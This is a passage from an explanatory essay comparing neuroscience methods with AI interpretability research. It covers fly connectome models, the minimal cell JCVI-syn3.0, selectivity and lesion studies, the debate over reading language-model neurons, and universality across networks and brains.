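The fly and worm studies tested different kinds of prediction, so the 91% doesn't show that wiring predicts function well in flies and badly in worms. Shiu and colleagues mostly asked yes-or-no questions about short routes from the senses to the muscles, and they didn't expect the predicted firing rates to be accurate. Randi and colleagues compared the size of the response in every pair of neurons they had measured, which is much harder to predict.

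Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, modelled 64 types of cell in the part of the fly's visual system that detects motion. The wiring, together with the assumption that cells of one type behave alike, reduced the number of unknown values from more than a million to 734. To set these, they trained the model to judge motion in films, without using any recordings from flies. They trained 50 models this way, which together correctly predicted whether a cell prefers brightening or darkening for all 32 types in which experiments had established this. The model that judged motion best got 30 right.

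Direction was harder to predict. T4c cells respond to upward motion in real flies. They also did so in some of the models, but in others they responded to downward motion, and in the rest they had no preferred direction. The average errors of these groups on the training task were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357. The correct group's error was only slightly lower than the others, so the wiring and the task together barely favoured it. In the models where T4c preferred downward motion, the preferences of two cell types that inhibit it were also swapped. An experimenter who measured T4c in a real fly could therefore rule out the wrong models and learn about the other two types.

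Lappalainen and colleagues then tested their approach on artificial networks trained to recognise handwritten digits, where they knew the right answer. For each one, they trained a second network on the same task, giving it the same connections but not their strengths. The activity of matching neurons had a typical correlation of 0.85 when 10% of the possible connections existed, and 0.38 when 80% did. When they also gave the second network rough estimates of the strengths, the correlation was above 0.9 however dense the connections were.

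This is encouraging for interpretability because, although trained networks are usually dense, their connection strengths are known exactly. It is less encouraging that Lappalainen and colleagues already knew what their circuit was for. Developers know they trained a language model to predict text, but that doesn't tell them what any particular part contributes.

Others have tried to interpret the fly's wiring without using a task. Seung (2024), in *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, argued from connections alone that six cell types help the fly to see shapes, and left the prediction for others to test. Some researchers had concluded from the wiring that signals can spread widely, because a short path joins almost any two neurons. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* (2024) found instead that the brain's activity is best described by small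 groups of neurons that hardly affect each other. According to the paper, researchers will have to stimulate neurons in living flies to find out how far signals travel.

None of these models is an emulation of a whole fly. The one by Shiu and colleagues leaves out electrical connections between neurons, neuropeptides, the shapes of cells and internal states such as hunger. FlyWire's images cover only the brain, so they cut off the neurons that carry commands to the body. In 2024 Lappalainen and colleagues wrote that researchers could now contemplate building a model of the whole animal, brain and body. If somebody attaches a simulated brain to a simulated body, a convincing walk will be weak evidence that the brain works like a fly's, because the models that got T4c's direction backwards estimated motion almost as well as the ones that got it right.

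### A cell with 473 genes

JCVI-syn3.0 is a bacterium that researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute made by removing as many genes as they could from a natural species. Their first designs all failed. According to Science News' *Scientists build minimum-genome bacterium*, they had left out genes of unknown function, which turned out to be about 32% of what the cell needed. The version they published in 2016 had 473 genes. *Essential metabolism for a minimal cell* (2019) reports that they could not name a specific function for 149 of these genes, or even suggest a broad category for 79 of the 149.

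The number has fallen since then. Antczak, Michaelis and Wass (2019), in *Environmental conditions shape the nature of a minimal bacterial genome*, used several prediction programs together to assign functions to 66 of the 149. In 2021 BioWorld's *Seven mostly unknown genes bring order to minimal genome cell division* reported that John Glass, one of the cell's makers, estimated that 85 to 100 genes were still unknown. Most recently, Mushegian, Yamamoto and colleagues (2026), in *Minimal organism JCVI-syn3.0, an engineered derivative of Mycoplasma mycoides*, put the unknown share at about 15%, which is roughly 65 of the 438 protein-coding genes.

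These counts aren't strictly comparable, because a "known" function can be an exact role or only a rough category, and many of the newer assignments are untested predictions. Mushegian and colleagues compared the sequences and predicted shapes of 56 unexplained proteins with those of known proteins. They found likely relatives for 16, though a relative is only a clue to what a protein does. Several of the 16 resemble parts of bacterial defences against viruses, which a cell growing alone in a rich broth shouldn't need. One essential protein resembles a toxin, but all four amino acids that such a toxin needs to work have changed. For some of the other genes, deletion may do harm only because it disrupts a neighbouring gene.

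Simulations have advanced faster than the explanation of individual genes. They use JCVI-syn3A, a slightly larger version that grows better. *Fundamental behaviors emerge from simulations of a living minimal cell* (Thornburg, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022) presented the first model to follow the whole cell's chemistry over time. *Bringing the genetically minimal cell to life on a computer in 4D* (Thornburg, Maytin and colleagues, 2026) added the cell's changing shape and simulated a complete cycle of growth, DNA copying and division in three dimensions. The model reproduces several measured quantities, including how long the cell's messenger RNA lasts and how many ribosomes (the machines that build proteins) it has. *Team simulates a living cell that grows and divides* (Yates, 2026) reports that simulating one 105-minute cycle takes six days, and that the simulated cycles came within two minutes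 of the real one on average.

The simulation doesn't follow individual atoms. Researchers are building more detailed models, such as the one in *Compartment‐guided assembly of large‐scale molecular models with Bentopy* (2026), which contains 7,193 proteins but is only half as wide as a real cell. The close match in timing is not a fully independent test, because the team used experimental results to refine the simulation. Even so, the simulation shows that people can predict a good deal about a cell without knowing what many of its genes do.

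Trained networks are an extreme case of this, since running one already simulates it perfectly and takes far less than six days of computing. Biologists studying the minimal cell have one advantage over interpretability researchers, because a genome comes divided into genes, and more than 240 of this cell's protein-coding genes closely resemble genes already studied in other organisms. A network's weights have no such divisions, and researchers have no comparable catalogue in which to look up a newly found feature.

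## What single-neuron recordings and lesions can show

The obvious way to divide a nervous system is into neurons, much as a genome is divided into genes. For much of the twentieth century, neuroscientists described neurons one at a time, partly because their electrodes could record only a few at once. Later they turned to studying populations of neurons. Interpretability researchers made a similar shift within about ten years, and in 2026 some of them argued for returning to single neurons.

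### From selective cells to population codes

In 1967 the neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski proposed that the brain contains "gnostic" cells, each standing for one familiar thing, such as a particular face. In 1972 Horace Barlow set out a more general "neuron doctrine", which held that perception depends on a few highly selective neurons being active in a mostly silent population. If so, someone who knew what each active neuron responds to would know what the animal perceives. Around that time, Charles Gross and colleagues were finding cells in the monkey's temporal lobe that responded to hands or faces, which seemed to fit these ideas.

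Cells in the motor cortex, which controls movement, fitted less well. A typical cell there fires most for reaches in one direction but also fires for many others. In 1986 Apostolos Georgopoulos and colleagues showed that they could work out a reach's direction by combining the firing rates of many such cells. Suppose four cells prefer right, up, left and down, and each fires 10 + 10·cos(d) spikes per second, where d is the angle between the reach and the cell's preferred direction. For a reach 30 degrees above rightward, they fire at 18.7, 15, 1.3 and 5. The "up" cell's rate alone doesn't determine the direction, because it is also 15 for a reach at 150 degrees. But right minus left is 17.3 and up minus down is 10, and an arrow 17.3 across and 10 up points at 30 degrees.

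A population of neurons can even carry information that no single cell in it seems to carry. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites 2013 work by Mattia Rigotti and colleagues on the prefrontal cortex, an area involved in planning. Rigotti's team excluded the individually selective cells and could still decode details of the animal's task from the rest.

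The XOR function shows one way this can happen. Let A be what an animal saw and B the rule it is following, each either 0 or 1. One cell fires when exactly one of A and B is 1, and a second fires when B is 1. Averaged over both rules, neither cell fires more for one value of A than for the other, so an experimenter would call neither selective for A. Yet A is 1 whenever exactly one of the two cells fires. Neuroscientists say a cell like the first, which responds to a combination of variables, has mixed selectivity.

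Neuroscientists still accept face cells after this change, but they now describe them differently. In 2017 Le Chang and Doris Tsao found that a face cell's response depends on a face's position along one axis in a space of possible faces. Many different faces can therefore excite the cell equally, so identifying a face takes a population of cells. Other researchers had already disturbed face perception by stimulating or silencing such cells. Hu and colleagues point out that those experiments showed that the cells mattered, but not what they computed.

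### Selectivity and importance in trained networks

Researchers who studied image networks also began with single neurons, and found many that responded to recognisable objects. In 2018 Ari Morcos and colleagues tested whether these selective neurons were the important ones. They scored each neuron by

selectivity = (a − b) / (a + b)

where a is its average activity for the class of image that excites it most and b its average for all the other classes. A neuron that averages 0.9 for cars and 0.1 for everything else scores 0.8. They then deleted neurons and measured how much worse the network classified images. Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2019), in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*, report that most deletions did little, and that selectivity had little relationship with the damage.

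The two-neuron XOR network, y = h1 − 2·h2, behaves similarly. The more selective neuron, h2, responds to only one of the four inputs, and deleting it makes one answer wrong. The other neuron, h1, responds to three inputs, and deleting it makes three answers wrong.

Overall accuracy may be an unfair measure, because a neuron that helps identify only one class can't affect it much. When researchers instead used the largest drop in accuracy for any single class, the correlation with selectivity was about 0.22, so selectivity accounted for roughly 5% of the variation. Some highly selective neurons were critical for one class, but many were unimportant. The total size of a neuron's weights was one of the best signs of its importance, and a recording of the neuron's responses doesn't reveal it.

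Language models provide a more extreme case. *Negative pre-activations differentiate syntax* (2025) describes a very small class of neurons whose removal makes a model collapse. These neurons help the model tell similar inputs apart, often inputs with words like "the" or "of". In early layers, they do much of this through negative pre-activations, which are negative values before the activation function is applied. A researcher who looked only at the texts that most excite a neuron would miss this.

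### Away from neurons

Polysemantic neurons gave interpretability researchers another reason to look beyond single neurons. Anthropic (2022) reported that neurons in large language models rarely seemed to match a clean feature, and Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding. The 2023 work studied a small language model whose median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, meaning that the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. Many researchers turned to sparse autoencoders instead.

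The features they found depend partly on the autoencoder. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that separately trained autoencoders can learn different features that occupy much the same subspaces. For example, one autoencoder might describe the activity of two neurons with the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another with (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Both pairs span the same plane, but they have no direction in common. Neurons at least have the advantage that everyone who studies a model gets the same list of them.

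### The case for going back to neurons

Nick Cammarata helped find the original examples of superposition at OpenAI and now works at the AI start-up Goodfire. In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that the field, including Cammarata, misread those examples. The best-known was a circuit in the image network InceptionV1, in which a car feature seemed to spread over neurons for dogs. Cammarata now says that no later neuron recovers the car feature from that combination, and knows of no second published circuit of the right kind. Cammarata also reinterprets the famous neuron for cats and cars as responding to a V shape that both contain, according to an October 2026 report by newsroomamerica.com.

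Cammarata attributes InceptionV1's tangled last layer to the network's architecture and to weak tools. With the same training data and model size, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret after changes that other engineers had introduced to make deep networks learn better. This is good evidence that the tangling was avoidable, but it doesn't rule out tangling elsewhere. In earlier work on language models in the Transformer Circuits Thread, researchers changed the activation function to make neurons more interpretable, and found signs that the change also hid other features by shrinking them and restoring them later.

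Cammarata thinks most of the remaining polysemanticity comes from "recursive generalization", in which a neuron starts to detect new things during training that are related to what it already detects. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata watched neurons change this way, which is better than guessing at the chain afterwards. But a clever enough person can find a chain between almost any two things, so a stricter test would be to predict what a neuron will detect next.

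The essay's main estimate counts poles rather than neurons. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) defines a pole as one sign of a neuron's activity. In many recent language models, a neuron's activity is the product of two numbers. One, the gate, works roughly like a ReLU, and the other can be positive or negative. If the gate is 2 and the other number is 3 or −3, the activity is 6 or −6. The neuron adds its activity times a fixed list of numbers to the token's list, so a negative activity subtracts what a positive one of the same size would add.

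In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Counting poles rather than neurons raises the single-job share, because a neuron whose two poles do unrelated jobs counts as two single-job poles. The estimate also depends on how much weak activity the auditor ignores and on what counts as one job. Cammarata acknowledges this and offers the estimate only as a rough guide.

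### What Goodfire measured

A month later, Cammarata and four colleagues published the technical companion. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. It is a mixture of experts, in which a router picks a few of many separate feedforward blocks for each token.

In their first experiment, a very large lesion, they set the weakest 92.2% of neuron activities in the chosen experts to zero at each token. The model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, rose by 2.9%. They conclude that a neuron has most of its effect when its activity is in the top or bottom 3% of its range.

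To find out what these strong activities do, they next traced which earlier neurons drove a given neuron and which later ones used its output, and grouped the occasions with similar connections into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the others. This is a better test than sorting the texts that excite a neuron, because it covers the neuron's projective field as well as its receptive field.

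AI agents ran experiments on neurons and wrote a description of each neuron. Another model used the descriptions to tell passages that excite a neuron from random text, and was right 95% of the time. This test is fairly easy, because a description can be too broad and still pass. For a neuron excited by passages about Colorado, the description "US states" would separate those passages from random text, even though it also fits passages about Ohio.

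A harder test replaced a neuron's strong activations with values that a model predicted from the description. This recovered 73% of the most that such a replacement could recover of the performance lost by deleting the neuron. If deletion raised the loss by 0.010 and the best possible replacement recovered 0.008 of that, the predicted values would recover about 0.006. The agents could also write texts that excited the neurons more than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. So the descriptions capture much of what makes a neuron fire strongly, though they may miss other things that excite it.

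Some of the best support comes from outside Goodfire. In work done during an Anthropic fellowship, Shone and Dunlap found that neurons rarely contribute two unrelated concepts at once. They give the example of a neuron that responds to both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the Gospel of John. The neuron looks polysemantic if one checks only its inputs, but it promotes the word "John" in both cases. They also found that researchers usually have to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but that those neurons mostly represent related concepts.

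In a second article, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They were about as good as trained methods at steering a model's behaviour.

### Replies to Goodfire

The essay drew praise and strong criticism. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, took a particular interest in it during talks about buying or working with Goodfire, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*. That gives Goodfire a commercial stake in the result, so independent checks matter more.

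The newsroomamerica.com report includes several critics' views. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch that leaves the underlying problems as hard as before. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found it interesting but didn't think it changed the big picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work.

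Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% can both be roughly right, because someone can label a neuron correctly without knowing how it works with thousands of others to produce an answer. Cammarata accepts that it is still an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

The most detailed criticism concerns those combinations. inneratom-ai repeated Goodfire's large lesion on 23 models and measured how many neurons each model had to keep per token to limit the rise in its loss to 2.9%. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger absolute number.

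| Model family | Smallest and largest model (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million and 27 billion | 14,000 and 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion and 14 billion | 31,000 and 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 billion and 7 billion | 45,000 and 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 billion and 8 billion | 121,000 and 170,000 |

At ten words per neuron, describing what the largest Gemma model does at a single token would take nearly three million words, which is hard to reconcile with the standard that an explanation should be shorter than what it explains. However, a researcher explaining one particular answer can often ignore most of those neurons, and inneratom-ai credits the research group Transluce with showing that circuits built from neurons can be both small and faithful.

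Goodfire's lesion of a mixture-of-experts model left out one expert, which is active for every token. Counting that expert, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons, not 7.8%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which had already sorted the tokens before the neurons received them. That may not apply to Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token's identity.

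In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), the pseudonymous testingthewaters asks which texts the results are based on. A description that predicts a neuron's activity in ordinary text may not hold for other inputs. The dispute about gratings and natural scenes in V1 raised the same problem. People want to interpret models largely to anticipate how they will behave in unfamiliar situations, so the essay proposes repeating the tests on gibberish, on prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, and on patterns the model has to learn from the prompt.

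Some of the disagreement comes from treating polysemanticity and superposition as the same thing. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists ways in which a neuron can respond to several features without superposition. The simplest is a network that stores two features in two neurons along the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1). Both neurons respond to both features, but there are no more features than neurons. Finding polysemantic neurons therefore doesn't establish superposition.

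Superposition could also exist in one part of a model and not in another. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects it in the residual stream, the list of numbers that a transformer keeps for each token, but not in the neurons of the feedforward steps. Linsefors argues that saving space matters more in the residual stream, and that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. If Linsefors is right, researchers could read neurons directly but would still need a way to unpack the residual stream. Cammarata's evidence is mostly about neurons, so it doesn't settle whether the residual stream has superposition.

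### Information that a network contains but doesn't use

Even when researchers study the right part, they can draw the wrong conclusion about it. A common mistake is to assume that a network uses whatever an experimenter can decode from it. Suppose we add a third input to the XOR network and a hidden neuron, h3, that copies it but has an outgoing weight of zero. A probe could read the third input perfectly from h3, but changing h3 would not affect the output.

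Hu and colleagues report that researchers can decode an object's category from many parts of the human visual system, but only some of those signals predict how people categorise the object. They also report that language models encode grammatical properties that their training task doesn't require, and that a probe's accuracy in reading a property is a poor guide to how much the model depends on it. Random-network controls don't show whether a model uses a property, because a trained network may have learned to represent it in one context and ignore it in another.

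The remedy is to change the information and see whether later activity and the output change as expected. Rigotti's result needs the same caution, because an experimenter's ability to decode a variable from the prefrontal cortex doesn't show that other brain areas decode it. Barrett and colleagues describe an experiment that comes closer to testing this. Animals controlled a device through a decoder connected to their recorded neurons, and experimenters then changed the decoder. The animals adapted when the new decoder needed combinations of activity that the population already produced, but not when it needed others. Evidently, the pattern in the population limited what the animals could learn to do and wasn't just a convenient summary of the recordings.

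### Lesions and compensation

A lesion's effect shows that something depended on the missing part, but not what the part did. The transistors whose loss stopped only *Donkey Kong* were one example, and songbirds are another. Timothy Otchy and colleagues (2015) found that temporarily silencing a region of the zebra finch's brain disrupted the bird's singing at once. Permanently destroying the region also disrupted the song, but the song later recovered.

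Hu and colleagues propose that suddenly silencing the region upsets circuits further along, so the effect of silencing alone doesn't show that the region produces the song or any part of it. Suppose a cell in one of those circuits fires when its total input exceeds 10. It gets a steady 5 from the region and a varying signal of up to 6 from elsewhere, so it fires whenever the varying signal exceeds 5. Without the region, its input never passes 6 and it stops firing. If its threshold then drifts down to 5, it again fires exactly when the varying signal exceeds 5. In this example, silencing the region stopped the cell completely even though the region contributed nothing to the pattern of the song. Recovery could also mean that another region had taken over, so comparing the two kinds of lesion can't by itself show whether the region normally helps produce the song.

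A trained network's weights stay fixed after an ablation unless someone retrains it, so it can't recover over several days, but it can compensate immediately. Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda (2024) ablated attention heads, the separate units that carry out a language model's attention steps, and found that later components partly made up for the loss, to a degree that varied between inputs.

This self-repair makes a part look less important than it is, whereas silencing the finch's brain region made that region look more important than it was. If a head normally adds 4 points to the right answer's score, and later components add 3 extra points when the head is removed, the score falls by only 1. A researcher can detect the compensation by measuring the head's contribution directly, or by holding the later components at their usual activity during the ablation.

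Combining lesions can tell researchers more than any one alone. Hu and colleagues describe a 2016 study by Nuo Li and colleagues in which mice had to remember which movement to make. Activity on both sides of the front of the brain predicted the coming movement. When the researchers briefly silenced one side, its pattern of activity soon recovered, but when they silenced both, the pattern did not recover before the animal had to respond. So each side could maintain the plan and restore it in the other. Silencing just one side might have suggested that neither was essential. The same approach would reveal the redundancy in a network where two neurons copy the same input and either is enough to produce the output.

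### Five principles and the Dallas experiment

Hu and colleagues turn these lessons into five principles. All five rest on a more basic principle, that what researchers find depends partly on how they measure it.

- The choice of what to study, such as neurons, features or populations, is itself a hypothesis.
- Information that a system represents is not necessarily information that it uses.
- Showing that a part matters is different from showing what it does.
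- Knowing what each part does is different from knowing how the parts depend on each other.
- Researchers should look for what stays the same across conditions and systems, and use it to reconsider what they chose to study.

In the Dallas experiment, Lindsey and colleagues replaced Claude's Texas features with California's, and Claude answered "Sacramento". This showed that Claude uses the information those features carry, and it gave good evidence of what the features do.

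The experiment provides weaker evidence about how the parts depend on each other, because it doesn't show how much the direct link from Dallas to Austin could do alone. Researchers could find out by blocking each route separately and then both together, as with the two sides of the mouse's brain.

Features were also only one possible unit of study. Other researchers have since used neurons to study the same kind of question in another language model, and found small sets of neurons that represent the state and can change the answer. The two-step route therefore seems better supported than any particular list of the parts that carry it out. Researchers following the fifth principle look for this kind of stability.

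The principles are more useful for finding gaps in an argument than for deciding when it is good enough. Hu and colleagues want researchers to apply them repeatedly, with each answer raising new questions, but don't say when to stop. The principles also don't require testing every possible level of description. A team could follow all five principles and still choose a description that fits every experiment so far but fails on the next one.

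## Whether the same mechanisms recur across networks and brains

A description that passes every test on one network may still fail on another. Zoologists can learn about fruit flies in general from a few specimens, because one fly's anatomy is much like another's. Olah and colleagues claim that trained networks are alike in this way too, which they call universality.

### Similar features and similar circuits

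Weak universality means that separately trained networks develop similar features. Researchers usually test this by running the same inputs through two networks and looking for parts whose activities rise and fall together. Strong universality means that the networks also connect those features into similar circuits. This takes more work to test because researchers have to compare weights, or change matching parts in both networks and see whether the effects match.

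Two networks can give the same outputs without sharing any features. The counting network for XOR has hidden neurons h1 and h2, and the other XOR network has g1 and g2. Over the four inputs, the correlation between either h neuron and either g neuron is always 0 or −0.33. Networks can also share features but differ in their circuits. Changing the −2 in the counting network to −1 leaves its hidden neurons unchanged but makes it compute a different function.

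*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) separates four kinds of similarity between networks, modelled on Marr's levels. Networks may produce the same outputs, follow the same steps, hold the same information, or have individual parts that do the same jobs. The two XOR networks are alike only in their outputs.

### Neurons that recur in language models

Gurnee and colleagues looked for recurring neurons under favourable conditions. They compared five copies of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, that had the same architecture and training data and differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights. They ran 100 million tokens through all five and scored each neuron in one copy by

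excess correlation = average over the other copies of (best match among real neurons − best match among random mixtures of neurons)

The subtraction matters because the best match among tens of thousands of candidates will score fairly high by chance. Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if it scored above 0.5, a cut-off they admit is arbitrary. In the medium-sized GPT-2, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons passed, or about 1.3%. The share was 4.2% in the small GPT-2 and 1.3% in Pythia-160m, another small model.

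The neurons that did recur were unusually easy to interpret. Some responded to a single word, others to a comma in the previous position or to medical text, and 18 of the 26 letters each had a neuron that responded to it. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) followed five models through training and found that such neurons appeared early, that over 80% of them were still universal at later stages, and that ablating them significantly raised the models' loss.

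These percentages probably understate how much the networks have in common, because the method matches neurons one to one. Cammarata trained versions of an image network over a 300-fold range of sizes, and reports that a small version may have one neuron for cars where a large version has many neurons for particular kinds of car. Suppose the large version has five such neurons, one for each of five equally common kinds. Each would correlate with the small version's car neuron at only about 0.45 (the square root of 1/5). None would pass the cut-off, even though both networks represent cars.

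The networks were also more alike in their general layout than in their individual neurons. In all five copies of the medium GPT-2, neurons that make a particular set of tokens more likely became common about halfway through the layers. Near the end, neurons that make such a set less likely outnumbered them. Gurnee and colleagues found much the same sequence in five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

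Later comparisons are similarly mixed. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) maps the internal structure of small language models as they train, and reports an "astonishing degree of universality" in the overall shape across four training runs with different random seeds. One part of that shape developed differently in two of the runs. The paper acknowledges a tension between wanting networks to look alike and wanting a method that can detect real differences, since a coarse enough map will look the same for any network.

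*What, Where, and How* (2026) compares models of computer code and argues that universality isn't a single yes-or-no question. The same languages shared more of their circuits in each model, but the amount they shared differed between models. The paper also points out that such comparisons are difficult in practice because researchers train a separate sparse autoencoder for each model, so a feature in one autoencoder may have no counterpart in another.

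### One algorithm or two for modular addition

The best-known dispute about circuits concerns modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, where 10 + 3 = 1. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how a small transformer did this for a larger set of numbers. The network placed the numbers around a circle and added their angles. On a clock, 10 is at 300 degrees and 3 is at 90. The sum is 390 degrees, which is 30 degrees past a full turn, where the 1 is.

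Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, named this the Clock algorithm and described another, the Pizza algorithm, which uses the point halfway between the two numbers. On an ordinary clock, 1 + 3, 12 + 4 and 10 + 6 all make 4, and their halfway points all lie on the line that joins 2 and 8. A network can therefore find the answer from which line the halfway point is on. The method fails for opposite numbers such as 11 and 5, whose halfway point is the centre, where all the lines cross.

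The two algorithms give each possible answer c a different score, where w is the angle between neighbouring numbers:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor in the Pizza formula is zero for two numbers on opposite sides of a circle. Zhong and colleagues trained networks to add modulo 59 and isolated one circle at a time in a network whose attention weights were fixed. The Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the outputs, compared with 75% for the Clock formula. One circle alone gave the right answer 33% of the time. Three circles with different spacings were right 91% of the time, because each worked for some pairs of numbers on which the others failed.

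When Zhong and colleagues gradually increased the role of attention, the networks switched from Pizza to Clock, with wider networks switching at higher levels of attention. Many networks fitted neither description. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers, and 6–12% of the deeper ones, passed a strict test of whether they arranged the numbers in circles. Some of the others used lines or twisted curves. If networks this small could learn such different solutions to the same problem, there seemed little hope of finding common circuits in large ones.

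Two papers in 2025 challenged that conclusion. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined hundreds of networks, as well as two that Zhong and colleagues had published as examples of Clock and Pizza. They grouped the neurons that shared a circle and studied each group as a whole. In both kinds of network, each group's first-layer activity formed the same flat disc, the shape expected of Pizza. They concluded that the Clock circuit is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally.

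McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, proposed that all these solutions use a single algorithm based on the Chinese remainder theorem. For example, 10 is the only whole number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. Similarly, each group of neurons narrows the answer down to numbers that are close together on its own circle, and combining a few circles leaves one answer. The theory predicts that the number of circles grows with the logarithm of the modulus, so squaring the modulus should only about double their number. Networks of both supposed kinds followed this pattern.

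That successful prediction is a good reason to prefer the unified account, at least for modular addition, the only task on which these two papers tested it. But McCracken and colleagues achieve this unity partly by describing the networks more abstractly. They compare the networks to programs that run the same search with different data structures. Any two networks that add correctly are the same if described abstractly enough, so a claim of universality means little without a stated level of description at which the networks should match. Whichever account is right, the circles recur widely, and *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) lists seven earlier studies that found them.

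### Visual features in networks and brains

Image networks usually learn striped filters in their first layer, similar to the Gabor functions that describe simple cells in V1. This is probably the most reliable match between networks and brains, but it is weak evidence of shared circuits. Striped filters are an efficient way to describe natural images, so quite different learning procedures produce them. Even Lehky and Sejnowski's shading network developed something like them.

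A more specific case is the high-low frequency detector, a neuron that responds to fine detail on one side of its receptive field and coarse patterns on the other, as when a furry animal stands in front of a blurred background. Researchers first described these detectors in artificial networks. Olah wrote in 2021 that every vision network he had studied contained them.

Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, reported something similar in mice. They tested which changes to an image barely affect a V1 neuron's response. They recorded neurons while a mouse viewed 5,100 photographs, and overnight they trained a network to predict the responses. They then used the network to design 20 images for each neuron that should each produce at least 85% of that neuron's strongest response while differing from each other as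 much as possible. When they showed these images to the same neurons the next day, the responses were about 75% as strong as those to each neuron's best image.

Many neurons had a receptive field with two parts, one that required a fixed pattern and one that accepted any piece of a certain texture. In about 77% of neurons, the texture part preferred finer detail than the fixed part. When Ding and colleagues tested the model neurons on images made of gratings, 99% responded most to an image with a boundary between two regions, whereas most simulated simple and complex cells preferred a single grating.

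Ding and colleagues used a trained network to generate the images, so the results might partly reflect the network's own features. They reduced this worry by testing the images in living mice and by getting similar images from a network with a different architecture. They drew the comparison with high-low frequency detectors only when discussing their results and didn't test it as a prediction, so they hadn't set a criterion in advance for what would count as a match. The mouse cells also tolerate shifts in the texture, which isn't part of the usual description of the detectors in artificial networks. The result supports the weak form of universality, but Ding and colleagues didn't compare the circuits that produce these responses in mice and networks.

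### The grid-cell dispute

A grid cell is a neuron that fires whenever an animal reaches any point of a hexagonal lattice across the floor. Many neuroscientists think these cells, which are found near the hippocampus, help with path integration, or tracking one's position by adding up one's movements. If networks trained only on path integration also developed grid cells, that would be striking evidence that brains and networks converge on the same mechanisms.

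Several groups have reported that the same mechanisms recur across networks and brains. In *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*, Sorscher, Mel and colleagues found hexagonal grids in path-integrating networks whose neurons could not have negative activity. They reported that these networks fitted recordings from animals better than hand-designed models did. In *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks*, Li, Deng and Wang (2020) found grid-like activity even in networks trained on tasks unrelated to space, though their navigation networks developed it only with suitable training settings.

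Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022), in *No free lunch from deep learning in neuroscience*, trained networks with a wide range of settings and came to the opposite conclusion. Grid-like units appeared only with biologically unrealistic settings and lacked important properties of real grid cells. Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*, add that the networks almost always learned to path-integrate but almost never developed grids unless the researchers had built them in by other means.

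One influential choice is how the network has to report its position. In many of these models, it must reproduce the activity of simulated place cells, each of which responds around one spot. The modeller may give these cells a simple bell-shaped response (a Gaussian), or subtract a wider bell curve from a narrower one to make a "difference of Gaussians". If the two curves have widths of 1 and 2 and equal total weight, the strength of a wave with frequency k in the second kind of response is

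S(k) = exp(−k²/2) − exp(−2k²)

This is zero at k = 0 and highest at about k = 0.96, which corresponds to a pattern that repeats every 6.5 units. For a single bell curve, only the first term remains, and it favours no particular spacing because it is highest at k = 0. A modeller who chooses the difference of Gaussians therefore favours a repeating pattern with a particular spacing before training starts.

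Path integration is still relevant. *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (2026), a review of the theories, reports that the demand for an efficient code of position can produce hexagonal cells by itself, but their axes point in different directions. Adding path integration lines the axes up, as in real animals, so on this account it helps to explain the alignment of the grids more than their existence. A referee of the review noted the criticism that models like Sorscher's try to establish both what grid cells are for and which biological constraints produce them. Researchers can assume one to investigate the other, but when they adjust both until grids appear, the match is much weaker evidence for either.

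### Language models and the brain

Comparisons with the brain's language areas are newer. They are also less direct, because scanners average over many thousands of neurons. *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models* (2026) used features from a sparse autoencoder to predict scans of people's language areas. The predictions relied disproportionately on very general features that made up 0.4% of the autoencoder's features, and many of the same features helped predict different people's scans.

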